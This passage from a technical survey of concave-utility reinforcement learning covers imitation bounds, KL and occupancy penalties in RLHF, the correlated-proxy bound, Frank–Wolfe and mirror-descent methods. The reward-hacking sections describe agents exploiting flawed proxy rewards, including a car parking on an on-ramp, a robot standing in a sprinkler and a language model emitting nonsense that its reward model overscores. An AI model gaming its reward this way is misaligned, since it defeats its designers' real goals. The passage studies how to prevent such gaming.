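When matching is only approximate, the guarantees for the experts' return are much like those in the single-agent case, as *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) notes. For the Nash gap, *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) gives a bound that shrinks with more demonstrations but is multiplied by the largest ratio, over states, of how often a best response visits the state to how often the experts do. The ratio is infinite if a best response reaches a state the experts never visit.

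Bergerault and colleagues also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a fully known two-player game with a single round. But they show that if each expert's policy is optimal whatever the others do, and cloning reproduces each of the n agents' action probabilities to within ε on average, the Nash gap is at most 2nε/(1 − γ)².

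## Reward combined with a penalty for leaving a reference policy

Pure imitation needs no reward, and pure reward maximisation needs no demonstrator. Many applications fall in between: an acceptable policy already exists, and the available reward is useful but not fully trustworthy. The usual objective is then

F(d) = ⟨r,d⟩ − λD(d,d_0),

where d_0 is the occupancy measure of the existing policy π_0, called the reference policy, D is a divergence and λ > 0 is its weight. F is concave whenever D is convex in d.

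As λ grows, the optimum approaches d_0, so the problem becomes imitation learning with the reference policy as the expert. As λ shrinks to 0, the reward dominates, but most divergences in use are still infinite if the learner visits a state-action pair that the reference never visits. With these divergences, the limit is the policy with the highest reward among those that visit only pairs the reference also visits.

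For example, suppose that in the two-state environment γ = 0.5, each step at B gives a reward of 1, and the reference takes the action leading to B with probability 0.1 in both states. Under a KL penalty on action probabilities, the optimal probability of that action is 0.105 at λ = 10, 0.155 at λ = 1 and 0.943 at λ = 0.1. If the reference never took the action, the optimal probability would be 0 at every λ.

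### Action penalties and occupancy penalties

An action penalty compares the two policies state by state and averages over the states the learner visits:

Σ_s d(s) KL(π(·|s)‖π_0(·|s)) = −H_π(d) − Σ d(s,a) log π_0(a|s).

The first term on the right is convex because policy entropy is concave, and the second is linear. The penalty therefore amounts to adding λ log π_0(a|s) to the reward and giving policy entropy the weight λ. The soft Bellman equation carries over as

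V(s) = λ log Σ_a π_0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ),

and the optimal policy is proportional to π_0(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/λ). With a uniform reference, this is the ordinary entropy bonus. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) applies the same theory to language models, one token at a time.

An occupancy penalty compares the visitation measures themselves. The KL divergence KL(d‖d_0) is also convex and, as in the comparison with cloning, equals the action penalty plus Σ_s d(s) log[d(s)/d_0(s)], which penalises visiting states at different rates from the reference policy. The optimal measure, which Neu and colleagues derive for average reward, is proportional to d_0(s,a) exp(A(s,a)/λ), where A is the advantage. As in REPS, a single constant normalises the measure over all states and actions.

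The extra term can be much larger than the action penalty. Suppose γ = 0.99 in the two-state environment and both policies stay at B once they arrive. The reference leaves A with probability 0.001 per step and the learner with probability 0.01. No action probability differs by more than 0.009, but d(B) is 0.090 for the reference and 0.497 for the learner. The action penalty is 0.007, while the KL divergence between the occupancy measures is 0.559. If each step at B gives a reward of 1, the learner gets 0.407 more reward than the reference. The action penalty outweighs this gain only when λ exceeds about 58, whereas an occupancy penalty does so once λ exceeds about 0.73.

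KL(d‖d_0) is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the action penalty, or 100 times here. To see why, suppose the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. The KL divergence between the two policies' full histories up to that point is the action penalty divided by 1 − γ. The occupancy measure is the distribution of only the last state-action pair in each history, and discarding information cannot increase a KL divergence. Because the ratio is bounded, a large enough λ can make up for the weakness of an action penalty, but it also suppresses harmless changes of action that barely affect where the agent goes.

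### Fine-tuning a language model

The most common use of an action penalty is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train a language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model before this stage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained.

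Each state is again the text so far, and each action is the next token. Given a prompt x, a response y = (y_1, …, y_T) has probability π(y|x) = Π_t π(y_t|x,y_{<t}), where y_{<t} is the text before token t. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log[π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)] = Σ_t log[π(y_t|x,y_{<t})/π_0(y_t|x,y_{<t})].

Now average both sides over responses drawn from π. Term t does not depend on anything after token t, and averaging it over y_t with the prefix held fixed gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Therefore

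KL(π(·|x)‖π_0(·|x)) = Σ_t E[ KL(π(·|x,y_{<t})‖π_0(·|x,y_{<t})) ],

with prefixes drawn from π. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) gives the same proof. As *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) points out, the response probabilities must include the decision to stop.

In the discounted case, KL(d‖d_0) is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the action penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proved that it equals this bound if exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state, as with text prefixes. For text, the two kinds of KL penalty therefore differ only in their weight.

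Laidlaw and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, and they expect the two penalties to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, the user's or tool's replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel from the log-ratio, so the penalties stay equal. They can differ if many transcripts lead to the same state, as when the state is the contents of a database.

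For a single prompt, the objective is Σ_y π(y|x)r(x,y) − λKL(π(·|x)‖π_0(·|x)), which is concave in the response probabilities. At the optimum, the derivative r(x,y) − λ log[π(y|x)/π_0(y|x)] − λ must be the same for every response, because the probabilities have to sum to 1. Solving for π gives

π\*(y|x) = π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_0(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/λ).

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) interprets π\* as an energy-based model in which the reward is the negative energy. Summing over all possible responses is intractable, so practical algorithms approximate π\* by sampling.

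The formula also shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose the reference gives probability 0.9 to an ordinary response with reward 0, 0.1 to a better one with reward 1, and one in a million to a nonsensical response that the reward model mistakenly scores at 3. The optimal policy produces the nonsensical response with probability 0.0002 at λ = 0.5, 0.17 at λ = 0.2 and 0.9998 at λ = 0.1.

As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, and the penalty is applied at each token as λ times that token's log-ratio. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the gradient of the whole-response KL weights each token by the log-ratios of that token and all later ones. A common token-level version uses only the token's own log-ratio, so it ignores how a token affects later penalties. Neu and colleagues criticised A3C's entropy bonus for the same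 omission.

### The correlated-proxy bound

Laidlaw and colleagues asked when this kind of penalty protects against a flawed reward. Let r̃ be the proxy reward that the agent optimises and r the true reward, which the designer cannot write down. They call r̃ a correlated proxy if r̃(s,a) and r(s,a) have a correlation ρ > 0 over state-action pairs drawn from d_0. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for r̃ has a lower true return than the reference policy.

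The definition rules out proxies such as −r but allows the two rewards to disagree completely on state-action pairs the reference policy never visits. It also applies to learned rewards, since the correlation is at least 1 − ε whenever the mean squared error of r̃ under d_0 is at most ε times the variance of r.

The bound uses the chi-squared divergence, χ²(d‖d_0) = Σ (d − d_0)²/d_0. With σ and σ̃ for the standard deviations of r and r̃ under d_0,

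⟨r, d − d_0⟩/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [ ⟨r̃, d − d_0⟩/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(d‖d_0)) ],

for any policy that never takes a state-action pair the reference never takes.

To prove the bound, we shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under d_0, and call the results z and z̃. The difference z̃ − ρz then has variance 1 − ρ² under d_0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of this difference can change by at most √(1 − ρ²) √χ² between d_0 and d. Rearranging gives the bound.

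This suggests maximising ⟨r̃,d⟩ − λ√χ²(d‖d_0) with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²). The objective is concave because √χ² is a weighted Euclidean distance between d and d_0. Unlike the KL divergence, this distance has a kink at d_0, so a large enough finite λ makes d_0 exactly optimal.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no action penalty built from an f-divergence gives a comparable guarantee. In their counterexample, the agent sometimes starts in a state where it stays until it takes an action that moves it permanently to another state. The true reward is 1 before the move and −1 after it, and the proxy reward has the opposite signs. Two other states, where the true and proxy rewards agree, bring the overall correlation between them to ρ.

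With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the reference moves with probability 0.01 per step. Doubling that to 0.02 raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount. The KL action penalty is only 0.0003 before weighting. The weighted χ² term, computed over states, is 0.144, which more than cancels the proxy gain. As γ approaches 1, the action penalty vanishes but the loss of true return remains. However, the environment in the proof is chosen after the penalty is fixed, so the proof rules out a universal formula but does not rule out a weight tuned to one environment.

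### The experiments

The experiments covered five environments:

- Traffic: self-driving cars merge among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Without a penalty, a car parks on the on-ramp so that the motorway keeps flowing.
- Pandemic: the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits political costs.
- Glucose: the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of health.
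- Gridworld: a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.
- RLHF: a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a discriminator like GAIL's to estimate log(d/d_0), then used the gradient of the penalised objective as the reward for PPO, a policy gradient method. They call the algorithm occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). The table gives median true returns over five runs, at the best λ for each method. Returns for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

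| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

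The advantage of occupancy penalties is large for glucose and the gridworld and small for traffic. It also depends on the version, since penalising only the state marginal with χ² gave −2.18 in traffic, much worse than either action penalty. The best λ is the one with the highest true return, which a designer could not measure in practice.

In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, which makes occupancy and action penalties the same, so they compare the KL and χ² divergences. The reference policy scored 16.37, the KL penalty 16.81 and the χ² penalty 16.94. The χ² runs were also more consistent. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they won 52% to 54% of comparisons against the reference, while the KL runs won 12% to 54%.

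A χ² penalty might help in cases like the nonsense response above, because raising that response's probability from one in a million to one half gives a χ² divergence of about 250,000 but a KL divergence of only about 6.2.

One result does not fit the theory. In the glucose environment, the occupancy χ² method scored −113.3 at λ = σ̃, far below the reference's −72.6. The penalty at that weight is at least as strong as the bound requires, so an exact optimiser could never do worse than the reference. The likely cause is approximation in either the discriminator or the policy training.

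Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) reran ORPO in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. It beat the reference policy in four of the five environments, but in the pandemic environment it scored −12.84 against the reference's −12.01. They found that the original discriminator received too few updates, which let the policy visit state-action pairs the reference never visits. Training the discriminator more raised the pandemic score to −11.06 but lowered true returns in the traffic and gridworld environments.

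They also replaced the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy. If m is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the worst-case true gain is

ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − m²).

The sharper formula is a minimum of linear functions of d, so it is also concave. When m is positive, the formula is positive exactly when m² > (1 − ρ²)χ², which is also the condition for the original bound to be positive. The sharper formula ranks policies differently but does not prove that any more of them are improvements.

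Policies trained on this objective had far better worst-case scores than ORPO's, for example −268 against −19,600 in the traffic environment. But the reference policy scores 0 on this measure, and the new policies scored below 0 in all five environments, so the theory did not guarantee that they would improve on the reference. Their true returns were still higher than the reference's in all five.

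### Poor references and uninformative proxies

If the reference policy is poor, the learner is guaranteed only to do no worse than it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the learner is guaranteed to be near-optimal when the reference already is. The problem is harder if the reference never visits the good states, because the bound does not apply to policies that visit them. In the pandemic environment, the best result with any penalty was −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

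Even with a decent reference policy, the bound may not guarantee improvement for any policy. For every ρ strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both the proxy and the true return, but no policy makes the bound positive.

The guarantee is weak when the correlation is weak. The guaranteed gain in true return is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ², which is 0.63√χ² at ρ = 0.9 and 0.05√χ² at ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0, the worst-case true gain is −√(χ² − m²), which is never positive, so the penalty can still limit how far the agent strays but cannot guarantee an improvement in true return.

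Designers rarely know the correlation ρ, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose it. In the pandemic environment, their method beat the reference policy when they assumed a correlation of 0.7 or more and did worse than the reference at every lower value. They suggest estimating the correlation by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's state-action pairs.

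## Solving a concave objective with a sequence of rewards

Most of the concave utilities in the earlier sections have no Bellman equation, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm cannot maximise them directly. It can still do so indirectly, by solving a sequence of ordinary reward problems. The method adapts an algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for quadratic programming. Each round has three steps:

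1. Compute the gradient reward ∇F(d) at the current occupancy measure d.
2. Find a policy that maximises expected return under this reward. Its occupancy measure d′ is the best response.
3. Move to (1 − η)d + ηd′, where the step size η lies between 0 and 1.

A mixture policy implements the third step by following the new policy with probability η and the old mixture otherwise, so d stays in the occupancy polytope K.

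In the two-state environment with γ = 0.9, the uniform policy has d(B) = 0.45. When the objective is state entropy, the gradient reward at this starting policy, −log d(s) − 1, is −0.402 at A and −0.201 at B, so the best response is to go to B and stay there, which gives d(B) = 0.9. A step of η = 1/9 towards it moves d(B) to 0.45 + (0.9 − 0.45)/9 = 0.5, where entropy is at its maximum.

Keeping only the latest best response would not work. At d(B) = 0.9, the gradient reward is higher at A, so the next best response stays at A forever. The one after that goes back to B. The agent alternates between d(B) = 0.9, where the entropy is 0.325, and d(B) = 0, where it is 0. Neither is near the maximum of 0.693. An even mixture of the two policies has d(B) = 0.45 and an entropy of 0.688. Guarantees for this method therefore apply to the mixture, not to its last policy.

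We can also use the best response d′ to decide when to stop. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the shortfall of d is at most ⟨∇F(d), d′ − d⟩. For the uniform policy, this bound is 0.090 and the true shortfall is 0.005.

In a small environment, the recovery formula turns the final mixture into a single stationary policy. In this example, it gives p = 0.511 and q = 0.6, which lies on the line of optimal policies p + q = 1/γ. With neural network policies, tabulating d(s,a) is infeasible, so people usually store every policy in the mixture.

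### The convergence rate

Hazan and colleagues applied this method to exploration in 2018. Their algorithm calls two subroutines, a planner and an estimator. The planner takes a reward function and outputs a policy whose return is within ε₁ of the best. The estimator takes a policy and outputs an estimate of its state marginal, with an error of at most ε₀ in any entry.

The proof assumes that F is β-smooth, meaning roughly that its gradient changes by at most β times the change in d, and that no entry of the gradient exceeds B in size. Let d\* be the best occupancy measure, d_t the mixture's after t rounds, and g_t = F(d\*) − F(d_t) the shortfall. If both subroutines are exact, three inequalities hold:

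- F(d_{t+1}) ≥ F(d_t) + η⟨∇F(d_t), d′ − d_t⟩ − βη², by smoothness
- ⟨∇F(d_t), d′⟩ ≥ ⟨∇F(d_t), d\*⟩, because d′ is the best response
- ⟨∇F(d_t), d\* − d_t⟩ ≥ g_t, by concavity.

Together they give

g_{t+1} ≤ (1 − η)g_t + βη².

Each round removes a fraction η of the shortfall and adds at most βη², so after T rounds it is at most (1 − η)^T g_0 + βη. Errors in the subroutines add at most ε₁ + 2βε₀.

Hazan and colleagues set η = ε₀ = 0.1ε/β and ε₁ = 0.1ε. After

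T = (10β/ε) log(10B/ε)

rounds, the terms sum to less than ε. The number of states does not appear in this formula, although it can enter through β.

A fixed step size leaves a permanent error of up to βη. In the example, the gradient reward is the same everywhere at d(B) = 0.5, so the planner may return any policy. If it returns "stay at A", the next step of 1/9 moves d(B) to 0.444, and later steps move it to 0.495, 0.540 and 0.480. It keeps moving between 0.444 and 0.545, where the entropy is at least 0.687.

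### Smoothing the entropy

Entropy does not satisfy the assumptions, because −log d(s) grows without limit as d(s) approaches 0. Hazan and colleagues replace it with

H_σ(d) = −Σ d(s) log(d(s) + σ),

which differs from the true entropy by at most σ times the number of states |S| and is smooth with β = 2/σ. To keep the approximation error well below ε, σ must be about ε/|S|. This makes β proportional to |S|/ε, and the number of rounds grows as |S|/ε² instead of 1/ε.

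The resulting guarantee is very pessimistic. For two states and ε = 0.01, it holds only after more than 50 million rounds, although one well-chosen step was enough in the example.

### MountainCar, Pendulum and Ant

Hazan and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments with the algorithm on three simulated control tasks, using the utility −KL(u‖d), where u is the uniform distribution over states. Its gradient reward is u(s)/d(s), so halving how often the agent visits a state doubles the reward there. This can push the agent harder towards rarely visited states than entropy does.

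In MountainCar, an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill. This task and Pendulum both have two state variables. The estimator divided the state space into a 10×9 grid for MountainCar and an 8×8 grid for Pendulum, then counted visits to each cell. The planner was REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, with a network of 128 hidden units. In each round, it started from the previous round's policy and trained for 400 episodes on MountainCar and 200 on Pendulum.

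Ant, a four-legged robot, has 29 state variables. The estimator kept the robot's horizontal position and compressed the other 27 variables into 5 random combinations. The planner was soft actor-critic, which received the full state and in each round trained for 30 episodes of 5,000 steps.

The entropy of the mixture rose from round to round on all three tasks. As the mixture grew, the ant also visited more distinct positions in the same amount of time, averaged over 20 runs. The only baseline was an agent that acts at random, so the experiments do not compare the method with other exploration algorithms.

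The theorem's guarantee barely applies to the ant experiment, where the grid has 16² × 15⁵, or about 194 million, cells. Each density estimate came from 100,000 steps, far too few for the accuracy that the proof requires. The method seems to work better with rough estimates than the theory suggests.

### The game behind the algorithm

The conjugate formula from the first section leads to a more general method. With f = −F, it reads

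F(d) = min over r of L(d,r), where L(d,r) = ⟨r,d⟩ + f∗(−r).

Maximising F is therefore a game between two algorithms. The policy player chooses d to maximise L, and the reward player chooses r to minimise it. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (2021) uses the name "Fenchel game" for this construction in general convex optimisation. Zahavy and colleagues apply it to occupancy measures, with costs in place of rewards.

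For a fixed r, the policy player faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and for a fixed d, the best r is the gradient reward. The players play K rounds, and the output is the average d̄ of the occupancy measures d_1, …, d_K. Solving the game for the best r and then training a policy on that r is not enough because, by the earlier lemma, a fixed reward may have the wrong set of optimal policies.

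A player's average regret is how much better, per round, it could have done with the best single choice in hindsight. With r_k for the reward in round k, the two regrets are

- R_policy = max over d of (1/K) Σ L(d,r_k) − (1/K) Σ L(d_k,r_k)
- R_reward = (1/K) Σ L(d_k,r_k) − min over r of (1/K) Σ L(d_k,r).

The theorem is that F(d\*) − F(d̄) ≤ R_policy + R_reward.

The proof adds the two regrets. The terms with both d_k and r_k cancel, which leaves the maximum over d of the average of L(d,r_k), minus the minimum over r of the average of L(d_k,r). Because L is affine in d, the average of L(d_k,r) is L(d̄,r), so the minimum is F(d̄). Every L(d,r_k) is at least the minimum over r of L(d,r), which is F(d), so the maximum is at least F(d\*). The sum of the regrets is therefore at least F(d\*) − F(d̄).

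Zahavy and colleagues take the theorem from work by Abernethy and Wang in 2017. If both regrets shrink as 1/√K, so does the shortfall.

*Understanding Modern Techniques in Optimization* (2021) extends the regret bound to weighted averages, which can converge faster. *Faster Rates for Convex-Concave Games* (2018) shows that the game reproduces the Frank–Wolfe algorithm if the policy player always gives the best response, the reward player uses the gradient at the average so far, and round t has weight t. The step size is then the usual 2/(t + 2), counting t from 0. The weights also remove a logarithmic factor from the rate.

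In the example, under this schedule, d(B) goes through 0.9, 0.3, 0.6, 0.36, 0.54, 0.386, 0.514, 0.4 and 0.5. The best responses still jump between 0.9 and 0, but the average settles because each new policy gets less weight in it.

### Which players give which algorithm

Zahavy and colleagues showed that many existing methods are versions of this game with different players.

The reward player can "follow the leader", choosing the reward that would have been best against all previous policies, which is the gradient reward at their average occupancy measure. Or it can use mirror descent, which keeps each new reward close to the last. The policy player can compute a full best response in every round or make a single reinforcement learning update. The table gives their objectives as functions to maximise.

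| Objective | Reward player | Policy player | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | Follow the leader | Single updates | Standard reinforcement learning |
| State-action entropy | Follow the leader | Best response | Frank–Wolfe exploration |
| −‖d − d_E‖² | Follow the leader | Best response | Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning |
| −(largest entry of \|d − d_E\|) | Mirror descent | Best response | Syed and Schapire's apprenticeship learning |
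| Reward with a cost limit | Mirror descent | Single updates | Constrained MDP methods |
| −(distance from d to a convex set) | Mirror descent | Best response | Finding a policy that satisfies convex constraints |
| −(largest excess cost over the expert) | Mirror descent | Single updates | Wasserstein GAIL |
| −JS(d,d_E) | Follow the leader | Single updates | GAIL |

(Their table lists GAIL under KL(d‖d_E), but their derivation gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A corrected version of the paper also withdraws the "gradient correction" to DIAYN's reward.)

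The projection algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's 2004 paper is Frank–Wolfe with a gradient reward proportional to d_E − d. Their max-margin algorithm is a variant that recomputes the weights of all previous policies in every round. This variant's error shrinks geometrically on a polytope, which fits Abbeel and Ng's observation that it converged faster. In the state-entropy example, the variant would need only the two extreme policies, since weights of 5/9 on going to B and 4/9 on staying at A give d(B) = 0.5.

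Constraints illustrate why the average matters. Suppose each step at B earns a reward of 1 but also has a cost of 1, and the expected cost ⟨c,d⟩ must not exceed 0.5. The reward player sets a penalty μ ≥ 0 per unit of cost, so the policy player receives r − μc, which is 1 − μ at B and 0 at A. The best response goes to B if μ is below 1, which breaks the limit with d(B) = 0.9, and stays at A if μ is above 1, which earns nothing. At μ = 1 every policy is a best response. The reward player raises μ when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, and the mixture of policies approaches d(B) = 0.5. The mixture respects the limit only on average, because each episode follows one of its policies.

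The regret theorem applies to the average of all the policies, whereas users of GAIL normally keep the latest one. GAIL's practical success therefore does not follow directly from the theorem.

For practical problems, Zahavy and colleagues recommend taking whichever deep reinforcement learning algorithm already works well in the domain and training it on the changing gradient reward.

### Unknown dynamics

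If the transition probabilities are unknown, both planning and estimating d require data. Hazan and colleagues based their planner on E³, Kearns and Singh's 2002 algorithm. E³ treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there m times. In its model of the environment, the agent can never leave an unknown state and receives the maximum reward there. The best policy in this model is either nearly optimal in the real environment or likely to reach an unknown state and gather new data. The second case can occur only a limited number of times, and the transition counts remain useful when the reward changes.

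The estimator, by contrast, runs fresh episodes in every round. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

B³|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)²) + β³/ε³

episodes. The second term comes from about β/ε rounds with β²/ε² episodes of estimation in each. For entropy, where β is proportional to |S|/ε, it becomes |S|³/ε⁶.

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues questioned whether maximising entropy is an efficient way to gather data for later tasks in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They showed that an entropy error of order 1/|S| is enough for good coverage, and estimated the complexity of reaching it with the 2018 algorithm at |S|⁵. That matches the first term of the bound at ε = 1/|S|, but the second term is larger, at |S|⁹.

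Their alternative learns to reach each state at each time step by running a standard algorithm with a reward of 1 for being there. It then collects data by following policies chosen at random from those it has learned. It can ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because they contribute almost nothing to any return. The transition model estimated from this data is accurate enough to plan for any number of rewards, even if someone chooses each reward after seeing the previous results. The number of episodes needed is proportional to |S|²|A|/ε² times a power of the episode length, and they prove that the dependence on |S|, |A| and ε is optimal up to logarithms.

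The game produces such a sequence of rewards, so every round can use the same dataset. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses this idea to bring several expected returns into a target set. Its reward player adjusts the weights on the returns by gradient descent, and a reward-free method supplies each best response.

Zahavy and colleagues tried to reduce the number of steps by replacing full best responses with single updates. Their policy player was UCRL2, which plans in the most favourable environment consistent with its data. They proved that this approach needs about 1/ε² steps, compared with 1/ε³ for approximate best responses.

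However, they point out that both results assume the reward player already knows the occupancy measure d. In practice it must estimate d from samples, and running new episodes for every policy brings the total back to 1/ε³. They conjecture that using all past data to learn the transition probabilities, then computing d from those, would achieve 1/ε².

For entropy, Tiapkin and colleagues removed the extra overhead in 2023 with a different game. One player forecasts which state-action pairs the agent will visit, and the agent receives log(1/q(s,a)) for visiting a pair to which the forecast gives probability q(s,a). When the forecast equals d, the expected reward is the joint entropy, and any other forecast gives a higher expected reward. To make the forecast, the player adds one to the number of past visits to each pair and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding one keeps the reward finite,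 so the method needs no separate smoothing.

This game needs only one episode from each policy. A single episode estimates one policy's visits poorly, but the forecast depends on the average over all policies so far, where the sampling errors largely cancel.

Tiapkin and colleagues converted earlier bounds to episodes of H steps for comparison. In the table, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The table omits logarithmic factors.

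| Algorithm | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | H⁴S²A/ε³ + S³/ε⁶ |
| Cheung (2019) | H⁴S²A/ε² + H³S/ε³ |
| Zahavy and colleagues | H⁴S²A/(δ²ε²) + H³S/ε³ |
| Forecasting game | H⁴S²A/ε² + HSA/ε |
| Forecasting game with policy entropy | H²SA/ε² + H⁸S⁴A/ε |

Tiapkin and colleagues assumed the ε³ term for Zahavy and colleagues, taking it from Cheung because the original paper does not specify how many samples estimation requires. In the last row, the leading term grows with S rather than S². For small ε, finding one policy with nearly maximal entropy therefore takes fewer samples than collecting data that will serve every possible reward.

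### Mirror descent without a stored mixture

A mixture of thousands of neural networks is awkward to store. Marin Moreno, Brégère and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model-Based Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning through Greedy Mirror Descent*, avoid it by changing a single policy gradually. They work with episodes of N steps, where the utility F is a sum of concave functions, one for the visit frequencies at each step. Their algorithm, MD-CURL, repeats the update

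d_{k+1} = argmax over d of [ ⟨∇F(d_k), d⟩ − (1/τ) Γ(d,d_k) ].

This is the mirror descent scheme from the section on entropies, with the gradient reward replacing the fixed reward r. Here τ is the learning rate, and Γ is the KL action penalty with reference policy π_k, summed over the steps of the episode.

As with other action penalties, the solution has a closed form,

π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(τQ_k(s,a)),

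where Q_k comes from the corresponding soft Bellman equation. The algorithm works backwards through the episode once per update and needs no costly projection onto the set of valid occupancy measures.

In the state-entropy example, the discounted version of this update with learning rate τ = 1 takes d(B) from 0.45 under the uniform policy to 0.491, 0.498 and 0.4996. The policy approaches p = q = 0.556, a single stationary policy that is optimal for state entropy. With τ = 10, the first update overshoots to d(B) = 0.773 and the second brings it below 0.001, much like the best responses.

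For the convergence proof, suppose that no gradient is larger than L in the appropriate norm. The standard analysis of mirror descent bounds the average of ⟨∇F(d_k), d\* − d_k⟩ over K updates by

Γ(d\*,d_0)/(τK) + τL²/2.

With the best τ, the bound becomes L√(2Γ(d\*,d_0)/K). By concavity, the shortfall of each d_k is at most its term in the average, so at least one policy in the sequence has a shortfall no larger than the bound. If the first policy is uniform, Γ(d\*,d_0) is at most N log|A|.

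The guarantee is for the best policy in the sequence, but the published algorithm returns the last one. When the dynamics are known, we can easily fix this by evaluating F after every update and keeping the best policy so far. The theorem also needs bounded gradients, so entropy again requires smoothing.

Marin Moreno and colleagues tested MD-CURL on an 11×11 grid with four rooms connected by doors, in episodes of 40 steps. It converged about as fast as an earlier mirror descent method for mean-field games. That method had performed best in a 2022 survey but had no convergence proof for discrete updates.

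### Objectives that change between episodes

The same group considers problems where the objective changes over time. One of their examples is a fleet of electric cars whose total charging should follow a different energy production target every day. In episode t the learner commits to a policy, observes the agent's behaviour and then sees the utility F_t. The learner's regret after T episodes is the total utility of the best fixed policy minus the total utility the learner achieved.

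Greedy MD-CURL, a 2024 algorithm, makes one mirror descent update per episode, treating its current estimate of the dynamics as exact. Its regret over T episodes grows as √T log T, so the average regret per episode goes to 0. The regret depends on the number of states only through the square root of a logarithm.

This result assumes that the next state is a known function of the state, the action and random noise whose distribution is unknown. For instance, the charging process would be known, but not when drivers arrive and leave. The learner can recover the noise from every transition, whichever action the agent takes, so it never has to explore.

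Marin Moreno, Eldowa and colleagues (2025), in *Online Episodic Convex Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption about the dynamics. Without it, a greedy learner can fail because the best fixed policy may visit states where the learner has no data. Errors in the estimated model there can make that policy look worse than it is, so the learner never collects the data that would correct them.

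Their algorithm adds a bonus to the gradient reward. At step n of the episode, the bonus for a state-action pair is

L(N − n)C / √(number of visits so far),

where L bounds how fast each step's utility can change, and C grows as √|S| up to logarithms. Pairs with no visits count as having one.

With high probability, the bonuses that any policy would collect in the estimated model are at least as large as the utility error the model makes about it. When we compare the learner with the best fixed policy, that policy's bonuses therefore cancel the model's errors about it. What remains is the learner's own bonuses, which shrink as it visits the same pairs again. With high probability the regret is at most of order

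L N³ |S|^{3/2} √(|A|T),

up to logarithms. The theorem requires each F_t to be concave with bounded slope, and the learner must see the whole function after the episode.

If F_t never changes, concavity implies that the mixture of the T policies falls short of the optimum by at most the regret divided by T, so about 1/ε² episodes are enough to reduce the shortfall to ε. The algorithm learns a transition model from all its past data and uses it to compute visit frequencies, as Zahavy and colleagues had proposed. Their conjecture therefore holds for episodes of fixed length and utilities with bounded slope, although the output is again a mixture.

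The experiments used the four-room grid with fixed objectives, so they tested the exploration bonus but not the response to changing goals. In one task, the agent had to distribute its final position among three distant targets, and the version with the bonus reached them much faster than Greedy MD-CURL. In the other, the agent had to reach a target while avoiding forbidden cells. The version with the bonus did both, while Greedy MD-CURL had not reached the target after 1,000 episodes. Greedy MD-CURL had done well in the 2024 tests with unknown dynamics, where either the entropy objective or strong noise already made the agent explore.

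Less feedback makes the problem harder. If the objective is linear and the learner sees rewards only for the state-action pairs it visits, the regret still grows as √T. For a general concave utility, Marin Moreno and colleagues assume that the learner sees only the value F_t(d) for the policy it used. The learner then has to estimate the gradient by randomly perturbing its policy, and the regret grows as T^{3/4}.

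They prove this rate in two cases. In the first, the dynamics are unknown, but every action in every state must have some minimum probability of leading to every other state. Deterministic environments with more than one state, such as the two-state example, don't satisfy this. In the second, the dynamics are known and every state only has to be reachable. More complicated methods achieve √T in general convex optimisation with this kind of feedback, but Marin Moreno and colleagues leave a practical version for occupancy measures to future work.

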